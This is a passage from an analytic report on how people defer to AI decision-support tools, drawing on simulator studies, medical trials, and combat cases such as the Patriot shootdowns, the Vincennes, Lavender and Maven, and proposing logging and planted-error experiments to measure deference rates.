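| 97% | 54% | 12% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 2% | 37% |

A short session can show less about deference when the tool is more accurate, because staffs see fewer mistakes. Suppose ten staffs each spend one session with a tool that makes 20 recommendations and is right 97% of the time. On average, the ten staffs will see about six mistakes in total, and five or six staffs will see none. Officers who see no mistakes may overestimate the tool's reliability.

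The column for two or more errors matters because catching one mistake may change how a staff treats the next. An experimenter can observe that change only in a session with at least two mistakes, and if the AI is right 97% of the time, only about one session in eight would have that many.

Real errors may also come in clusters, because one jammed sensor or outdated map can spoil every plan that depends on it. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes error-free sessions more common and leaves more errors in each of the others. A staff could receive no flawed plans in several simulator sessions and then a dozen in one night of war.

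Months of use differ from a short simulator session. A staff that receives 20 recommendations a day for 180 days gets 3,600, about 108 of them wrong if the tool is right 97% of the time. By the time most of those errors occur, the officers will have long experience of the tool being right.

### How months of use may change reliance

A long run of correct advice gives people less and less reason to check, which fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that constantly accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem among doctors, who are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. A volunteer who has just sat down to watch 12 short clips meets none of these conditions, but a headquarters in the third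 month of a war could easily meet all three.

People can also become comfortable with automation quickly. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had been testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 and had become so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. They also cite studies showing that some drivers began to misuse driver-assistance systems after only a few trips, and that drivers who first used a capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Officers who see a polished demonstration could similarly carry their trust over to a rougher version of the software they receive later.

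Factors expected to increase over-reliance do not always do so. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that alerts doctors to mistakes in prescriptions. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. The researchers had expected harder tasks and interruptions to make this over-reliance worse, but neither made a difference. An exercise organizer therefore can't assume that adding interruptions will make participants defer to AI as they would in a busy headquarters.

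When people notice a failure, their reliance can drop sharply. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online participants find their way out of a virtual office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. One version, which 129 people completed, showed a countdown and asked participants to act as if they were in a real emergency. Among those who had used the robot in the first round, 29 of the 30 (97%) whose robot had performed well chose it again, compared with 31 of the 60 (52%) whose robot had failed.

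But the participants first had to recognize the failure. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Robinette and colleagues dropped this and other failures that took participants too long to recognize, so their main results describe how people respond to fairly obvious errors. A bad military plan may be harder to recognize. If an attack fails, the staff may blame the weather, the enemy or the unit that carried it out, and keep trusting the tool that proposed it.

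Lost trust can also return. Robinette and colleagues mention a later virtual experiment in which a robot regained trust by apologizing at the right moment. Telling staff that the developers have fixed a fault might similarly restore their trust in planning software, whether or not the repair worked. Reliance could therefore rise over weeks of good advice, fall after a visible mistake and rise again, so two short sessions held a month apart with the same staff might produce quite different deference rates.

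### Whether people lose the skill to catch mistakes

An officer who wants to check a plan must know how to make one. The best evidence on whether AI weakens such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Detection software draws boxes around suspected polyps on the live video, much as the Australian researchers' labels marked people and objects.

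*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The researchers compared 795 procedures that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign the procedures at random, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop.

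A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide.

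| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterward neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The experienced doctors did not improve even while using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to the software, which would resemble the Australian trainees' indifference to the labels.

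The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. But their confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, so they cannot rule out a modest lasting loss.

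There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively reviewed the independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software did better. With so few doctors, the difference could be due as much to the individual doctors as to their training.

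Colonoscopy is a fairly close comparison for soldiers who watch drone video with AI labels, because in both jobs a person makes the same kind of visual judgment hundreds of times while software marks areas on the screen. The comparison is weaker for planning. A laboratory can confirm which growths were adenomas, but a staff seldom learns whether a plan it rejected would have worked. Without that feedback, officers may be slower than doctors to notice that they or the software have become worse. Unlike a patient, an enemy may also be trying to deceive the software.

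Some differences favor the military. Many people usually work on a plan, and any of them may object to it. Armed forces also already set aside time to practice without equipment they might lose. The civilian studies give good reason to measure deference and planning skill repeatedly over months, but their percentages should not be used as estimates for a military staff.

### Simulated danger and felt danger

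Longer use would not make a simulator frightening. The best-known attempt to add a sense of danger to a study of machine advice is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), which used a real robot, smoke and alarm. In the experiment, 26 people followed the robot to a room and were then tested on whether they would follow it again in an apparent fire. All 26 did, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

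Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. For some volunteers, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had both come in through.

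The team had expected people to abandon a robot that had already failed. Its earlier virtual work suggested they would, and *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) had reported a significant loss of trust after one failure. Chance does not easily explain the contrast. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has failed, the true rate could be as low as about 79% at the 95% confidence level, which is still well above the 52% in the virtual emergency.

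The results may mean that smoke and noise make people more obedient to machines. If so, calm simulator sessions underestimate deference in combat. But the two experiments also differed in when the robot failed. The virtual robot failed during one emergency and then offered to help in another. The physical robot failed while leading someone to a meeting room, and a volunteer could reasonably think that its makers had prepared it better for guiding people out of a fire.

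The 2016 team's additional trials support this second explanation. When the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, people began to doubt it. In one variation with six volunteers, it directed them to a dark room with a couch partly blocking the doorway. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past the couch, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit.

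The dark room is also a better test of deference, because sending people there was plainly bad advice. Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, since the robot might have had information about where the fire was. The main result, 26 out of 26, therefore shows strong reliance on a machine with a poor record, but not a 100% deference rate.

The volunteers may not have felt much danger either. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also suggested that people may have realized the fire was not real, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Robinette and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was difficult to tell whether virtual or physical simulations came closer to real emergencies.

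In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) wrote that he knew of only one physical test of an evacuation robot outside his own group's research. Only about 12% of evacuees in that test followed the robot, so people evidently do not always obey a robot that is physically present.

Other people's behavior may matter more. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used an online simulation in which a robot that had already made mistakes pointed one way while a computer-generated crowd ran the other. About 12% of participants followed the robot and 78% followed the crowd. When the robot also said it knew the closest exit, 44% followed it, although both exits were equally distant. In a headquarters, the crowd would be the rest of the staff. An officer who doubts a plan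 may find it easier to object when three colleagues look doubtful than when everyone else has begun to carry it out.

Later studies have tended to make the virtual danger more convincing. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, built a virtual university building in which a gunman attacks while a robot guides the participant. The robot gets lost twice before the attack, then tries to lead the participant past nearby exits toward a distant one near the gunman. To show participants that they didn't have to follow the robot, the researchers first let them explore another building freely. They planned to add suits that cause pain when the participant suffers a simulated injury.

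Holbrook and colleagues say that participants take the attack seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical studies. This claim is hard to check because they do not report what share of participants followed the robot, and because one of the two earlier studies they cite as real-world work was an online simulation by Nayyar and colleagues.

None of these studies reproduces what a senior commander feels. A platoon leader under fire may have something in common with a person in a smoke-filled hallway. A division commander may be many kilometers from the fighting and in little immediate danger, but exhausted and responsible for thousands of lives. Smoke machines can make people fear for themselves but not fear getting others killed, and the two fears might affect deference differently.

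### What simulators do well

Researchers can control conditions in a simulator in ways they can't in a field exercise. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024) argues that virtual reality is a controlled, repeatable and safe setting in which researchers can deliberately change a machine's reliability. In a simulator, a military staff can accept a disastrous plan without harming anyone.

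Behavior in simulators may also carry over to real settings better than the robot experiments suggest. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) cites work by Atkinson and Clark which found that human behavior carries over into virtual environments. But Wagner argues that for emergencies, researchers must support simulation results with physical experiments, because wrong conclusions could put people at greater risk.

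Simulators also record both what people do and what they say. In a different version of the virtual building, Robinette and colleagues offered participants a small bonus for getting out quickly. After the robot had failed, only 24 of 60 participants said they trusted it, but 42 chose to use it again. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that most people had stopped relying on the robot.

Participants' choices did not always reflect trust. Several used the failed robot again because they were curious what it would do, and only about half of all participants gave money as their main motive. Few commanders would follow a bad plan out of curiosity. When Robinette and colleagues presented the task as an emergency, participants' choices more closely matched their stated trust, so even an imaginary threat seems to have made people take the task more seriously.

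Better records can help explain such choices. Holbrook and colleagues track where participants look, how close they stay to the robot and how their pupils respond. Similar records for a planning tool could show whether an officer opened the original intelligence reports before approving a plan, and how long the reports stayed open. If the same staff returned every week for several months, researchers could see whether those checks became shorter as the tool kept being right.

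## Reports from combat

Evidence from war avoids the limits of simulators, but the public record of how people have used machine advice in combat consists mostly of disasters. Official investigators examined in detail how American crews using the Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and how the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. Evidence about the AI tools that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iran comes mainly from press reports, parts of which the armies and companies involved dispute.

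### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded signal, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The target was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, and both men aboard died.

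The British board of inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq had, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and to recognize generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

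DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more weight on the failed IFF and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

The crew accepted a wrong classification, so the case would count toward a deference rate. It is less clear whether the crew showed automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term applies only when people have contrary evidence available. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, writes that Patriot crews trusted the software over contradicting human observations, but the British board recorded no such observation for the Tornado. The symbol and the failed IFF check both indicated a missile.

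Before the second shootdown, on 2 April, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any shot, but the software stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s, reports that radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

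Central Command's account is different. It found that a battery and its coordination center had both mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If Hawley is right, a simple log would record that the headquarters accepted a false track, even though the officer in charge had not decided to shoot at it.

In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

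Investigators blamed Patriot's procedures, training and software development as well as its crews. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries had faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to follow everything else in the air. Hawley, who had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode in 1992, faults the Army for cutting crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, traces the trouble to Raytheon's software development process, in which soldiers could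 give feedback only when the design was nearly complete and too expensive to change.

Training exercises had exposed a serious weakness in IFF before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that in later tests of upgraded Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and they met situations they had not trained for. A fully scripted test would probably have missed these incidents.

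### Correct data aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire on it. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and displays their course, speed and altitude. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily, as an airliner would, but a sailor tracking aircraft repeatedly reported that it was descending toward the ship, as an attacker might. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct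 altitude on the console in front of him, but passed on the sailor's report without checking it. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the crew members who had reported the descent.

Senior commanders disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. Gen. George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

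This was roughly the opposite of the Tornado case, since the system's data were right and the crew acted against them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two cases in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, arguing that the Army had taught its crews to favor the machine, while the Navy had taught its crews to favor human judgment. They also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe wrote in his review that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out from its data.

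The crew misidentified the airliner partly because of a real signal. The ship picked up a military IFF code, probably from a fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator attributed it to the airliner. From then on, the crew believed they were tracking an F-14.

The crew may also have trusted correct computer data about the wrong aircraft. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) reports that Rogers asked about track 4474, the number the ship had first given the airliner. By then, Aegis had switched the airliner to another ship's number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The answer Rogers received, that 4474 was descending, therefore described the jet rather than the airliner. According to *Machine Failing*, Aegis did not alert operators when it changed a track number. It also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending,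 so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

The crew therefore ignored or misread correct data. They would have shown algorithm aversion only if they had looked at the data and decided that the machine was wrong. Better training in when to trust Aegis might not have prevented their mistake.

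Navy medical experts offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack overlook information that does not fit. According to *Machine Failing*, later researchers have given more weight to information overload and awkward displays. If expectation did play a part, officers who expect an attack may also accept a false AI warning of one and dismiss a correct AI message that the approaching aircraft is harmless. The average rate at which officers follow AI advice would not show this difference.

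David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture because of its Aegis radar, so he did not pass his conclusion on.

The Navy's tests of Aegis had not prepared anyone well for that morning. *Machine Failing* cites congressional auditors who had examined the tests before the shootdown and found that the threats came from a predictable area and that aircraft leaving the range showed crews a test was about to start. Crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the attack in advance. They also knew that there would be an attack, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had to decide whether there was one.

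### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an AI program that the Israeli army had reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* recounts that one of them described spending 20 seconds on each target and called this human role a "rubber stamp". The figure is that officer's description of personal practice, not a measured average.

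Fortune (2024) summarized the other main allegations, which it said it could not verify. Lavender allegedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. The list reached as many as 37,000 names. Officers were said to know that the system was only about 90% accurate, and to mostly check that the target was a man.

If these allegations are true, the check could catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a male civilian. A list of 37,000 names with a 10% error rate would contain 3,700 mistakes. One officer would need about 206 hours to check the whole list at 20 seconds per name, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name, so an army that wanted to use the list quickly would have a reason to shorten the checks. But the error rate does not show how often officers deferred to the software, because nobody has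 reported how many of the wrong names they removed.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack (statement reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). The military also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and said analysts must examine each target independently (The Washington Times, 2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is therefore largely about what Lavender's output meant and how carefully people checked it.

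Later coverage has disputed some of the conclusions drawn from the investigation. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, experts rejected the idea that weapons were escaping human control and attributed the destruction to concerted human decisions. That shifts the blame from the software to its users but does not refute the 20-second claim. The reports about Lavender remain "politically contested", as Talbert calls them.

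The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment seemed warier of AI than these reports suggest. Several explanations could reconcile the two.

The experiment and Lavender may have involved different tools and tasks. Participants in the experiment decided whether to approve a strike, whereas the military maintains that Lavender only supplied names for analysts to investigate. If that is true, 20 seconds may have been the length of one early step, and a fast first check is less alarming if someone else examines the target carefully afterward.

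Orders may have taken the decision away from the officers. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, notes that the sources described "permissive policies regarding civilian harm". If superiors had already settled which scores were high enough and how many civilian deaths were acceptable, an officer who distrusted Lavender could do little about it. The aversion in the experiment was strongest when a strike threatened many civilians, and such orders would keep officers from judging for themselves whether to accept that risk.

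Time pressure could have a similar effect. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that the hurried checks probably came from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and ordinary fatigue. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if officers had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. The remedy depends on the cause, since training people to be skeptical will not help if they have 20 seconds to check a target. But accepting a wrong target counts toward the deference rate whatever the reason.

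Unlike participants in a study, an officer working through a long list may also have expected that nobody would review any single decision. Finally, the reports may be inaccurate. Six people can't represent every unit, and they may have described the worst weeks. The military also has strong reasons to describe its checks as thorough.

Orders and time pressure seem the most useful explanations to investigate, because both the researchers and the officers could then be right. Shereshevsky cautions that the experiment is a single study and recommends examining when people rely on AI more or less. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a 20-second limit and a standing order on acceptable casualties. If the aversion disappeared, the two sets of evidence would be fairly consistent.

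### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staffs choose targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Maven reportedly included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

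That is one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't measure how long a person spent on each, because many teams presumably worked at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026.

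The deaths at the school are well established, but AI's role in them is not. The officials' explanation and the companies' statements could all be true, since software can work as its makers intended and still present an old record as current, and a person can then approve the target. If the record was out of date, staff working by hand from the same files might have chosen the same building.

The allegation about ignored warnings is more relevant to deference. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people fail to look at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Staff would show the weak form if they never opened a recent photograph of the school, and the strong form if they received a warning and still trusted the software. But staff may also disregard a warning because of an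 order or a deadline, or the warning may never reach the person making the decision. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, or whether Maven recommended the school at all.

### Why incidents cannot give a deference rate

Investigations of disasters reveal some of the wrong recommendations that people accepted, but almost nothing about how many they received.

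The Patriot figures are the most complete. The batteries fired at nine Iraqi missiles and, by mistake, at two aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements were friendly fire. (*Machine Failing* counts three out of 12 because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) But calculating how often crews deferred to the system when it was wrong also requires the number of false threats they saw. Their deference rate was 100% if they saw only two in the whole war, but 5% if they saw 40. They probably saw more than two, since pilots complained that Patriot radars often locked on to their aircraft, but there is no public count.

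The same war provides more evidence about *R*, the share of correct advice that people accept. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. With only nine cases, the true rate could still be as low as about 72% at the 95% confidence level. An estimate is possible because a real missile that a crew wrongly ignored would have left wreckage to investigate, unlike a false alarm that a crew rightly ignored.

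Some accepted errors also leave little trace. If software wrongly lists a man as a militant and a strike kills him, the army may record his death as that of a militant. By contrast, an air force notices within hours that a pilot is missing.

Even a careful review of every strike would not be enough. Suppose two staffs each carry out 860 strikes on an AI tool's advice, and reviewers later find that 60 of each staff's strikes hit the wrong target.

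| | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 540 |
| Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | 7% | 7% |
| Deference rate | 60% | 10% |

Reviewers would see identical results from the two staffs, even though Staff A accepted most of the bad advice it received and Staff B caught nine-tenths of it, because the outcomes differ only in the targets that nobody struck.

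Secrecy adds to the problem. The Pentagon published only a short summary of the Defense Science Board's Patriot report and kept the rest classified. The board had access to classified information but wrote that it still often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Records that a staff accepted a system's output may also provide little evidence of anyone's judgment if the staff was ordered to follow the software or if the system fires unless someone intervenes.

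### The records that would supply one

The *Vincennes* investigation is a good model, even though it concerned a single event. Investigators used the tapes to reconstruct, second by second, what Aegis had displayed and what operators had done at their consoles. One sailor had reported that the aircraft was descending, and three other crew members supported that account, but the tapes showed that it had never descended.

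An army that wanted to know its deference rate would need similar records for ordinary decisions as well as disasters.

| Record | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The advice shown, with any alternatives and warnings | Did Maven recommend the school in Minab? |
| Time spent and sources opened | Did an officer who took 20 seconds look at any other evidence? |
| The decision, any changes to the advice and the orders in force | Did the Patriot headquarters mean to fire? |
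| The truth established later, for rejected advice too | How many false threats did Patriot crews ignore? |

The first record should also include the options that the software discarded. Talbert worries most that an AI tool may show a commander one target and silently filter out the rest. The commander then cannot choose a better option, and a log of what appeared on the screen would suggest that none existed.

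Determining whether recommendations were right takes the most work, so reviewers should investigate a random sample that includes both accepted and rejected ones. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a sample of 500 would contain about 50 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate the deference rate to within about 14 percentage points if the cases are independent. The reviewers should not know what the staff decided, because knowing that officers struck a target may make it look more legitimate.

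They will not be able to settle every case, particularly when nobody visited the place afterward. Suppose they find 40 wrong recommendations, of which the staff accepted 20, and another 20 that they can't classify, of which the staff accepted 10. The deference rate in the sample is then between 40% and 60%, depending on which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong. This range is imprecise, but far more informative than anything now public about Lavender or Maven.

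Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon require logs that auditors can use, and name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. They point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, on the assumption that a person who approves a recommendation is exercising judgment. The logs would let the Pentagon check that assumption, and it could publish the resulting rate without revealing any targets.

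## Experiments that plant wrong advice

An experimenter can insert a tool's mistakes into a simulation and count how many people accept them. Logs from a war can also show how staffs handled such mistakes, but only after the mistakes have done damage. Aviation psychologists were planting mistakes in simulations by 1992. Jovchevski and colleagues recount how Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the healthy engine. The cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots shut down the healthy engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

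The 25% is as important as the 75%, because some pilots would probably have chosen the wrong engine anyway.

### A worked example: an infrared camera above thick cloud

The same method would work for a planning tool. An experimenter could build a task around a mistake like the one in DASH 2, where software chose an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

Suppose a staff has 20 minutes to choose an aircraft to search for a mobile missile launcher. A drone with an infrared camera could be overhead in 10 minutes, and a plane with radar in 30. The forecast shows thick cloud over the area all afternoon, and enemy air defenses force both aircraft to stay above it. Only the radar can see through the cloud, so the staff should send the plane. The planted advice is to send the drone because it will arrive sooner, which is true but not a sufficient reason to choose it.

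Before anyone takes part, the experimenter writes down the right answer and the scoring rules. Several experienced planners then solve the task without advice, and if they disagree, the experimenter drops it. The experimenter also gives the flawed plan to a few other officers, tells them it contains a mistake and asks them to find it. If hardly any of them can, the task would measure what people know about sensors rather than whether they defer to the advice.

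The experimenter then randomly assigns staffs to three groups. One group receives the flawed plan labeled as the AI's work, another receives the identical plan labeled as a human planner's, and the last receives no plan. Every staff has the forecast and a data sheet for each sensor. The two groups that receive a plan also work through several tasks with sound advice, because a staff that rejects the flawed plan may reject any plan it is given.

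During the task, the computer records which documents the staff opened, how long each stayed open, and what the staff decided. The simulation then plays out the decision. A staff that sent the drone sees only cloud on its screen, and the launcher escapes. Afterward, the experimenter explains which advice was false and why.

Here are some invented results for 40 staffs in each group:

| Group | Staffs that sent the drone | Share |
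|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan from the AI | 14 | 35% |
| Same plan from a human planner | 12 | 30% |
| No plan | 4 | 10% |

The deference rate for the AI's plan is 35%, but 10% of staffs chose the drone without any advice, so the plan misled about 25% of staffs. The human planner's plan misled about 20%. The difference of five percentage points could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +25 points.

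Records of what each staff checked would help explain why 14 of them accepted the wrong advice. Suppose 11 of those staffs never opened the forecast, while three read it and sent the drone anyway. Showing the forecast beside the plan might help the 11. The other three may have trusted the AI over the forecast, or may not have known that cloud blocks infrared. The experimenter would have to ask them which it was.

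The group with a human adviser is worth including because officers react to the source of advice. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (2024), Marchand, Maille and colleagues tested 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators in a simulated ground-attack mission. In each of 64 trials, a human controller and an AI drone supplied conflicting images of the target, and the participant had five seconds to pick one. When both sources had the same stated reliability, the operational aircrew chose the human's image 71% of the time. When the AI had the higher stated reliability, they chose the human's image only 28% of the time. Because the researchers matched the images so that neither looked like the better choice, the study measures which source aircrew prefer, not how often they accept wrong advice.

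### Planted errors among doctors

The most relevant recent experiments on experts come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The researchers had set out the scoring rules beforehand in a public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The three doctors who scored the answers did not know which physicians had received the errors.

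Physicians who received error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include the cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted overall gap of 14 points implies one of about 29 points on the three flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

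The trial is strong evidence that wrong advice harms trained professionals' performance, but it does not give the rate at which they follow it. The published scores don't show how often a physician's wrong diagnosis was the one the researchers had planted. The trial also had no group without advice, so the gap in scores combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Every physician had taken the 20-hour training, so the trial shows that the training did not fully protect them, but not whether it helped.

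More experience seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | When it was wrong |
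|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

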